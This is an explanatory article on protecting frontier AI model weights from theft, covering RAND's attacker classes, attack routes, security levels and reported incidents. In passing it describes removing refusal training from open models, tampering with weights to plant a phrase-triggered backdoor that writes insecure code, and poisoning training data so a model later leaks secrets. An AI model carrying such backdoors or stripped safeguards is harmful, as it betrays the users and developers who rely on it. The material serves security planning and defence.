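# Protecting frontier AI model weights, and the security posts advertised by the Frontier Model Forum

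## What model weights are and what a thief would gain

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough hardware can run the model. Protecting weights is a young branch of information security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, was an early attempt to map the field. It studies frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Sella Nevo, a co-author, said on its release that AI security had until recently been mainly a commercial concern, and that stronger models made it more important to keep them from people who would exploit them. The largest developers also work on the problem together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has advertised for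 security staff.

### Training, inference and the size of the file

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). It converts the text to numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the developer's computers run the calculation on a passage of text, compare the prediction with the actual next token, work out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and move it slightly in that direction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then adjusts the weights again so that the model follows instructions, solves harder problems and declines harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share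 of recent progress to techniques applied after initial training.

Inference means using the finished model. The weights no longer change, and the model repeats the calculation for each new token of an answer.

Most of the money goes into finding the right values. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. One chip working without pause at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 16,000 years for that, and 100,000 such chips would need two months. What remains at the end is the final value of each weight. The size of the file depends only on how many weights there are and how many bytes each one takes:

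1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Most frontier developers keep their weight counts secret, but a trillion is a realistic figure. Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, as a model of that scale. Rounding every weight to one byte would halve the file, often with little loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable drive sold in shops. RAND describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they cost so much more to make than to copy.

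### What the thief has, and what is still missing

Developers of closed-weight models share the weights only with those they authorise, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Whoever holds a stolen copy of a closed model can use it much like an open one, so experience with open models is the best available guide to what a thief could do.

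A thief gets the model's full capabilities for the cost of running it, but most of the safeguards stay with the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) depend on the developer's control over access, so they don't apply to someone running the model on private machines. Refusal training is part of the weights, but whoever holds them can often reverse it easily. Hobbyists routinely do this to open models, a practice they call "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

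The loss of oversight matters as much as the loss of refusals. When Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If someone runs a stolen copy, the developer can't see the requests and has no account to ban.

A thief who has the weights still needs hardware to run them, though perhaps less than one might expect. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, a 2-terabyte model fills eleven of them before any allowance for working space, which means a couple of servers. Heavy use by one person is also inexpensive. AISI estimated that a simulated attack on a network, using 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6, cost roughly $85 at Anthropic's list prices. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, however, and advanced chips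 are scarce in some of the places where a thief might want one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) relays a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had delayed releases because it lacked such chips. Scarcity also lowers the quality of the answers a thief can get because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, models now solve the hardest problems by using more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

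A thief would also need engineering skill to run the model well. Companies that host open models for others sometimes introduce bugs that subtly degrade the results, a problem that Ihle and colleagues (2026) had to account for in their measurements for *How far behind are open models*. Those companies work from published files for models that their developers want people to use. A thief may have to rebuild, without help, the code that runs the model, and might not notice that the model performs below its best.

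The thief also does not get the next model, or the training data, staff and computing power that will produce it.

A developer has no reliable way to undo the theft of its model weights. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, but stolen weights run on any suitable machine without any connection to the company that made them. AISI notes that once weights are openly released, the developer permanently loses the power to control access or withdraw the model, and copies can spread to private systems where nobody can monitor them. The same is true of stolen weights from the first copy onwards. Police might seize a drive, but nobody could show that it held the only copy. If the developer retired the model for its paying customers, the thief's version would still work. The stolen model would lose value as better models appeared, but it would keep its capabilities.

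### Harms that resemble weight theft

Tampering changes the contents of the weight file. An attacker with write access could, for example, retrain a model to produce insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The developer still has its model but can no longer rely on it. Unlike theft, tampering can be reversed if someone notices it and a clean backup exists.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They may fit on a few pages or in an engineer's memory, so limiting large file transfers does little to keep them from leaking. They are worth little without the computing power to train a model, but they may be worth more than any one set of weights to a rival that has it, because they also apply to later models. Stolen weights reveal part of this knowledge, such as the number and size of the layers, but not the training recipe.

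People can misuse a model through its normal interface without breaking in. The people Anthropic banned were using Claude as customers do, and Anthropic could act because it still controlled the model. Adversarial distillation, in which a rival breaks the provider's terms by training its own model on another model's answers at scale, also happens through the interface and doesn't involve taking the weights.

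A company's security staff protect its systems, data and models from unauthorised access or change. Its safety staff, a separate group, study and limit the harm a model could do through its behaviour or use.

### Does the open-weight lag make theft pointless?

One serious reason to doubt that weight theft matters much is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A thief would seem to have little reason to risk robbing a well-defended company when a roughly equivalent model will soon be free and legal to download.

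Several groups measured the lag in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Their results appear below with those of the sources already named.

| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
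| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average since January |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capability index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability index | 93 days |

Open models can already do damage, too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A criminal who wants that kind of help doesn't need stolen weights, so for ordinary crime the doubt seems largely right.

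However, it is weaker than the table suggests, partly because of the spread between public and private tests. Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. They expect the gap on real work to be larger still, though they call this speculation. They also say that faulty hosting may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

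The figures also measure only past gaps. Raschka takes the release date of an open model's weights and finds the first publicly available closed model with the same score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi still led the open models on 3 December, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days. A prospective thief would want to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The trend gives little guidance either. AISI found that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, whereas Ihle and colleagues found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months for Chinese models if chip controls and defences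 against distillation hold. If they do, the longer gap would also make a stolen model worth more to those who are behind.

AISI treats even a short lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Theft takes that time away, possibly without the defenders' knowledge. How much a few months matter depends on what the newest models can do that older ones could not, and progress is uneven. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI cautions that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

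A later test suggests that the most dangerous skills are among the slowest to spread. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which set a record among open models and which Moonshot had promoted as frontier-level in some categories. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and could not complete the hardest levels of a benchmark that uses real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

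All these comparisons measure from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An intruder in a developer's network could steal such a model before its launch. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. The two companies have withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much the models contributed or whether a thief could repeat the work with the weights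 alone. The companies also accept that adversaries may make similar discoveries on their own. They have nonetheless tightened security around their most capable models, and they are moving their own systems to new encryption years ahead of plan. For a state that wants to read other people's traffic, an open model released some months later would be a poor substitute for the stolen weights.

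## Who might steal weights, by what routes, and what has happened so far

Besides states, criminals could steal weights to sell or hold for ransom, and an employee might take a copy to a new employer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* groups attackers into five classes, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation |
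|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, or better ones who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on a low-priority job | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
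| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The strongest states, on their few most important operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The budgets cover only the operation, and attackers differ just as much in what they already have. An OC1 attacker starts from nothing, while an OC4 team has infrastructure from earlier operations, legal cover at home and access to intercepted communications. The price of an attack is therefore a poor guide to whether a state can carry it out. In RAND's example, a new way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

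The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A state will direct its full effort at an AI company only if it ranks the company among its most important targets.

Insiders fit awkwardly in OC3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang of ten professionals, but may already be able to open the files the gang wants. RAND groups the two because a company needs to invest about the same amount to stop either, although the defences only partly overlap.

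### The 38 routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct route by which an attacker could reach the weights or get closer to them. RAND included a route if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were never made public.

Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw, including a "zero-day", which the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. An attacker can also take over someone's login, often by deceiving its owner. The other two categories are defeating the system that checks who may open what, and avoiding that system by finding a badly configured server or a less secure copy of the file. A fifth category covers routes specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws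 in the software that trains and runs models, or copying a model through its public interface.

The remaining four go beyond the company's own computers. Attackers can tap communications or pick up the faint signals that equipment gives off. They can enter a building or plant a device in it. RAND's most extreme examples are an armed break-in and a military takeover. Attackers can go through a supplier whose products or staff the company trusts. They can bribe or extort the company's employees, or have a spy apply for a job there.

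For each route, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. For example, RAND puts an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software at less than 20%. The estimate rises to 20–40% for a lone professional, to 60–80% for a criminal group and for a standard state operation, and to more than 80% for a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. The table shows the scores for that route and for one from each of the other categories.

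| Category (number of routes) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Taking over logins (4) | Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Flaws in the access system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
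| AI-specific routes (5) | Flaws in the machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Suppliers (3) | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

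An amateur scores 1 on 28 of the 38 routes, but has roughly even odds on three of the others: exploiting outdated software, using exposed login details, and deceiving staff. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 routes, including all five that work through people. A company could close the easy routes with ordinary good practice, but that would do little to stop a state, which has many others.

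### How reliable the estimates are

These success rates are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It showed experts draft scores, asked what they would change, and brought some of them together in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. Some answered in ranges or in words, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

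The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker classes of attacker. Their views varied widely on spying, break-ins, suppliers, human agents, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Their main agreement about the AI-specific routes was that the uncertainty was large. The estimates are therefore least reliable for state attackers, with whom frontier developers have the least experience.

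A score is also not the chance of losing the weights. RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards them, and a whole theft usually takes several steps. If a theft needs three steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the thief completes all three only about a third of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

Repetition helps the attacker, though. If a single operation has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 80%:

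1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

Both calculations treat the steps or attempts as independent, which they rarely are in practice, because a company that catches one intruder will look harder for the next.

RAND asked the experts to assume an average technology firm with only basic defences, which is an easier target than a leading AI company. Daily Sabah relays a *Financial Times* report, based on two unnamed people, that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. If that is right, many of the scores overstate how easily an attacker could get into those two companies.

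On the other hand, attacks have become cheaper since 2024. RAND described its attackers by how many people and months they could commit, and AI models can now do part of that work. AISI estimated that one simulated attack on a network costs $85, so an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for eleven attempts. RAND foresaw some of this, marking social engineering (deceiving staff), password cracking and all five AI-specific routes as liable to change very rapidly.

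### Why knowledge is harder to guard than a file

A company can keep its weights in a few closely watched places, but it can't do that with the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) applies the same method to this knowledge. It uses the same five attacker classes and nine categories, and lists 44 routes.

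Six of those routes are specific to insights, and most of them would be useless for stealing a file of weights. A spy might watch or listen to the company's staff from inside or outside its premises, read a screen over someone's shoulder, or draw an employee into a revealing conversation. Former employees take what they know with them. An attacker might also plant material in training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

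A training method can exist in code, internal documentation and its developers' heads, so securing the code alone is not enough to protect it. The risk that someone will reveal it, on purpose or by accident, grows with the number of people who need it for their work. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of the method from how the finished model behaves.

Valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another and underlies today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a party conversation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power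 for the same result.

The study's 20 experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They also judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Exposed logins, misconfigured systems and indiscreet former employees take little skill to exploit because the company has already made the mistake. The company's own AI tools are a newer worry, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another.

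The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This hinders research, because researchers make progress by sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that keeping insights from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. They expect protecting insights to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because a company can secure a file without controlling what its researchers talk about.

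### Leaks, break-ins and insiders

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the incidents below that came to light in 2026 is a confirmed theft of weights either.

RAND, however, counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA, which Meta had offered to researchers who applied for it. In March 2023 an anonymous user posted the weights publicly online. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive described it as an old model and said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already given the files to outsiders. Stronger security on Meta's or Mistral's own systems would therefore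 not have prevented the leaks. Whether to call them theft is partly a matter of definition.

In the known break-ins at AI developers, intruders took things other than model weights. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. These details amounted to algorithmic insight, or at least discussion of it. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives had not made the breach public, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

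In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion that it attributed to Midnight Blizzard, a group working for the Russian state. The group had guessed the password of an old test account in late November 2023 and used it to read the email of senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed about six weeks later. It said at the time that it had no evidence of access to its AI systems. The case shows that state groups also use methods open to anyone, such as password guessing.

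The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and they later put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI supercomputers, including the chips, the networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The case did not concern model weights.

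Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, in the meantime, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither the offer nor the company, and that an intern used his ID card to make him seem to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

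A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

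In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, prosecutors could not prove that he had meant to help a state.

In April 2026 a few unauthorised people were able to use Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of organisations because hackers might exploit it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

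Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, traces the access to a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. The users located the model with the help of information from an earlier hack of Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. They then asked Mythos only for simple things such as websites, reportedly to avoid Anthropic's notice. Neither account describes any copying of weights, so Anthropic could still shut the users out once it identified the access.

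The hackers who breached Mercor got in through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data, roughly twice the size of a trillion-weight model. Mercor's defences may have been much weaker than a frontier developer's, but the hack suggests that thieves can move that much data out of a company in the AI industry.

In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours and reported what they had found, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), which rests on a single source. The team reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed source code or weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it closed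 the access the same day.

Someone with legitimate access played a part in at least three of these incidents (the Mistral leak, the Ding case and the Mythos case), and probably in the LLaMA leak too. This is consistent with the broad agreement among RAND's experts that insiders were a significant risk. The incidents do not show that insiders take more than states do, because the public hears of leaks when leakers publish and of employees when they stand trial.

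### What the lack of known thefts shows

Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer keeps its file and nothing stops working. Some thieves would reveal the theft by publishing the weights or demanding a ransom. An intelligence agency that ran the model on its own machines would have good reason to keep quiet, because a developer that learned of the theft would look for the security flaw and fix it.

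A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a particular model. Suppose also that a theft by a publicity-seeking criminal becomes public nine times out of ten, and a theft by a careful state one time out of ten. These numbers are invented. If no theft has come to light, the chance that one has happened falls to:

- Criminal: (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%
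- State: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

So the clean record is good evidence that no criminal has stolen the model to publish or ransom it. But it should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that a careful state has stolen it.

Some evidence suggests that capable attackers stay hidden. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check those recollections, but the public cases also show delays. Ding's uploads went on for almost a year, and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public more than a year later because a newspaper found out.

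Secret operations can become public years later, though. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, citing documents, that American spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A theft of weights in 2025 or 2026 could come out in the same way after a similar delay, so the public record will become more informative with time. So far it covers only a few years in which states have had much interest in frontier models.

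The case for taking state theft seriously rests mainly on what states have done to other well-defended targets, since the absence of reported thefts is no reason to believe that one has taken place. RAND's examples of severe breaches include those of American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme and Google. None of them was a theft of weights, but they make it hard to argue that a determined state could not steal them.

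States may also have had little reason to risk a break-in when comparable open models came out within months. That explanation becomes less convincing as developers hold back models with abilities that no open model has, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

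## The five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* pairs its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop an OC3 attacker such as a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee. For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

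General cybersecurity frameworks had increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. This suits a company that bears its own losses, but works less well when a theft would harm the public, because companies can have very different ideas of good protection. AI companies had begun to publish rules specifying which attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found that these rules did not yet include concrete plans for security measures.

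| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, software updates, access logs, commercial security products | Low; mostly stricter settings |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, outside reviews | Constant upkeep, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people with access, copy-resistant tools, insider-threat programme | Slower research, a larger and more experienced security team |
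| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, confidential computing | Much lower productivity, redesigned data centres |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access, highly trusted suppliers | New facilities and technology, severe limits on how anyone uses the model |

### What each level adds

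SL1 consists of ordinary good security practice. Staff need more than a password to log in, each account can access only what its owner needs, and the company records who opens sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, because a system built in-house is more likely to add flaws than to remove them. SL1 is cheap, but it reliably stops only the least capable attackers.

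At SL2 the company applies the fundamentals everywhere. Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and a separate system holds the encryption keys. Staff log in with physical security keys, which resist fake login pages. The company tracks every copy of the weights on its network, has outsiders review its defences, and rewards people who report flaws. The main danger is overlooking a system, such as an email system that nobody brought under the new rules. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at this level.

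Under SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already has an advantage it did not expect, such as a job there, an unknown software flaw, or a better understanding of the system than its builders have. The main response is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. The company keeps them on dedicated machines in a few central places, gives fewer people access, and requires those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the design and code tries to break in, and decoy systems help the security staff notice intruders. The company also monitors its suppliers, including those that provide the air conditioning.

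Much of the burden of SL3 falls on researchers, who can no longer experiment freely with the weights and must use narrower tools and wait for approvals. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks better tools can ease the conflict between security and research, because researchers who can run experiments through a restricted interface have less need for direct access to the weights.

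At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Staff keep unauthorised devices away from the machines and sometimes face integrity tests. The company also vets its investors, looks for unknown software flaws itself, and gives its security team the authority to refuse exceptions. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than SL3 does.

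SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3, and SL5 requires eight. The reason is that a state may hold many zero-days, each of which could open a layer. Suppose that one attacker gets through any single layer 50% of the time, and a stronger one 80% of the time. Their chances of getting through all the layers are:

| Layers | Attacker who beats a layer 50% of the time | Attacker who beats a layer 80% of the time |
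|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 64% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 41% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 17% |

The stronger attacker has slightly worse odds against eight layers than the weaker one has against two. These percentages are invented, and they hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, they protect the company no better than a single layer would.

At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve users. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and even people with approval can't take large amounts of data out of the room. Security comes before keeping the service running, so if a critical system breaks, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault.

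### What was feasible in 2024

In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent priorities that frontier companies had not yet fully carried out, and judged most of them feasible within about a year. The first was a security plan specifically for preventing weight theft. Six more came largely from the SL3 benchmark: central storage, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, an insider-threat programme, several layers of defence, and realistic attacks by outside testers. The last was confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the rest and not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND included it because the experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step.

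Other measures needed equipment that did not yet exist in usable form. Banks and other companies already protect encryption keys with sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND wanted a similar device that would hold the weights and answer requests but never release them. It also called for physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world, and for isolated networks on which staff could still train and study models. RAND had left out ideas that required novel research, so most of the remaining work was engineering. It still suggested that developing and installing such measures could take five years, or until about 2029, and it doubted that companies would begin unprompted. RAND judged at the time that nobody could achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

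### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a detailed specification for SL3. It sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, each a single requirement that a company can carry out and an assessor can check. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

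RAND designed the set so that a company could introduce it in stages over six to twelve months, though the actual time will depend on how much the company has already done. The set's numbered controls leave less room for interpretation than the 2024 benchmark, which consisted largely of short phrases such as "security-minded hardware sourcing" that two companies could read very differently.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that prepares the highest level, chose the same catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, explain that companies already using SP 800-53 can adopt the new requirements more easily and see exactly how they differ from their existing ones. Their draft prints NIST's text beside their additions, so readers can trace an attack to the controls that address it.

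RAND expected bribery to work for a criminal group more often than not. A gang might, for example, pay an engineer whose account can export the weights. The SL3 benchmark calls for approval by more than one person. The matching control in SP 800-53, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands. NIST lets each organisation choose the commands and advises rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

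Thiergart and colleagues narrow that choice for SL5 by telling companies to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their keys. One of the two people must hold the company's highest clearance, and technology must enforce the rule, for example by dividing a secret so that neither person can use it alone. An assessor can then read the list of commands, log in as one engineer, try to export the weights, and check whether the system blocks the export. A company at SL3 could use the same control but choose the people and commands less strictly.

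The gang might bribe two engineers, so other controls have to cover that case. PS-3 requires the company to screen people before giving them access, and PM-12 requires an insider-threat programme to detect warning signs afterwards. SC-7(10) requires the company to prevent data from leaving and to test those defences regularly. The SL5 draft relies chiefly on a hardware cap on outgoing data to meet this requirement, and the cap would still slow down two corrupt engineers who had every permission they needed.

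Some controls are too loosely worded to check this way. In a separate table of controls for AI, RAND asks developers to "encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." A company could comply whether it authorised ten people or a thousand, and the experts disagreed about that number in 2024.

### What SL5 would demand

The Task Force began work in March 2025, and its technical group now has about 100 members from frontier developers, data-centre operators and government. Its March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most routine controls to later versions.

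In the draft, the models that most need protection sit in "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature runs there, so researchers who want to experiment by typing in commands do so in the surrounding network.

The buildings would follow ICD 705, the standard for rooms where American officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and double-door entrances stop anyone from following a colleague in. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielded racks must weaken signals leaking from the computers by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Two people with the highest of five clearance levels must always be present, and everyone else needs an escort.

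Companies would vet staff with a private version of the US government's clearance questionnaire and screen them again every 13 to 18 months. People in sensitive posts would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those closest to the weights would have to accept limits on their later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure this is enough, because a company can't look into someone's past as a government can. In the draft, they leave open whether SL5 needs new legal powers or government help with vetting.

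The chips would have to protect the weights even from the server that contains the chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attack. The company would also have to screen all incoming data for material intended to corrupt its models. No existing method does this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

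Under this design, customers could not use a protected model over the internet. In *Security*, a talk at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) had listed as an open problem whether a company at SL5 could let anyone use its models at all. The draft keeps protected models for the company's own work, on the grounds that a model able to automate AI research will earn more by doing that research than by serving customers. A company that depends on sales of its best model would find this very hard to accept.

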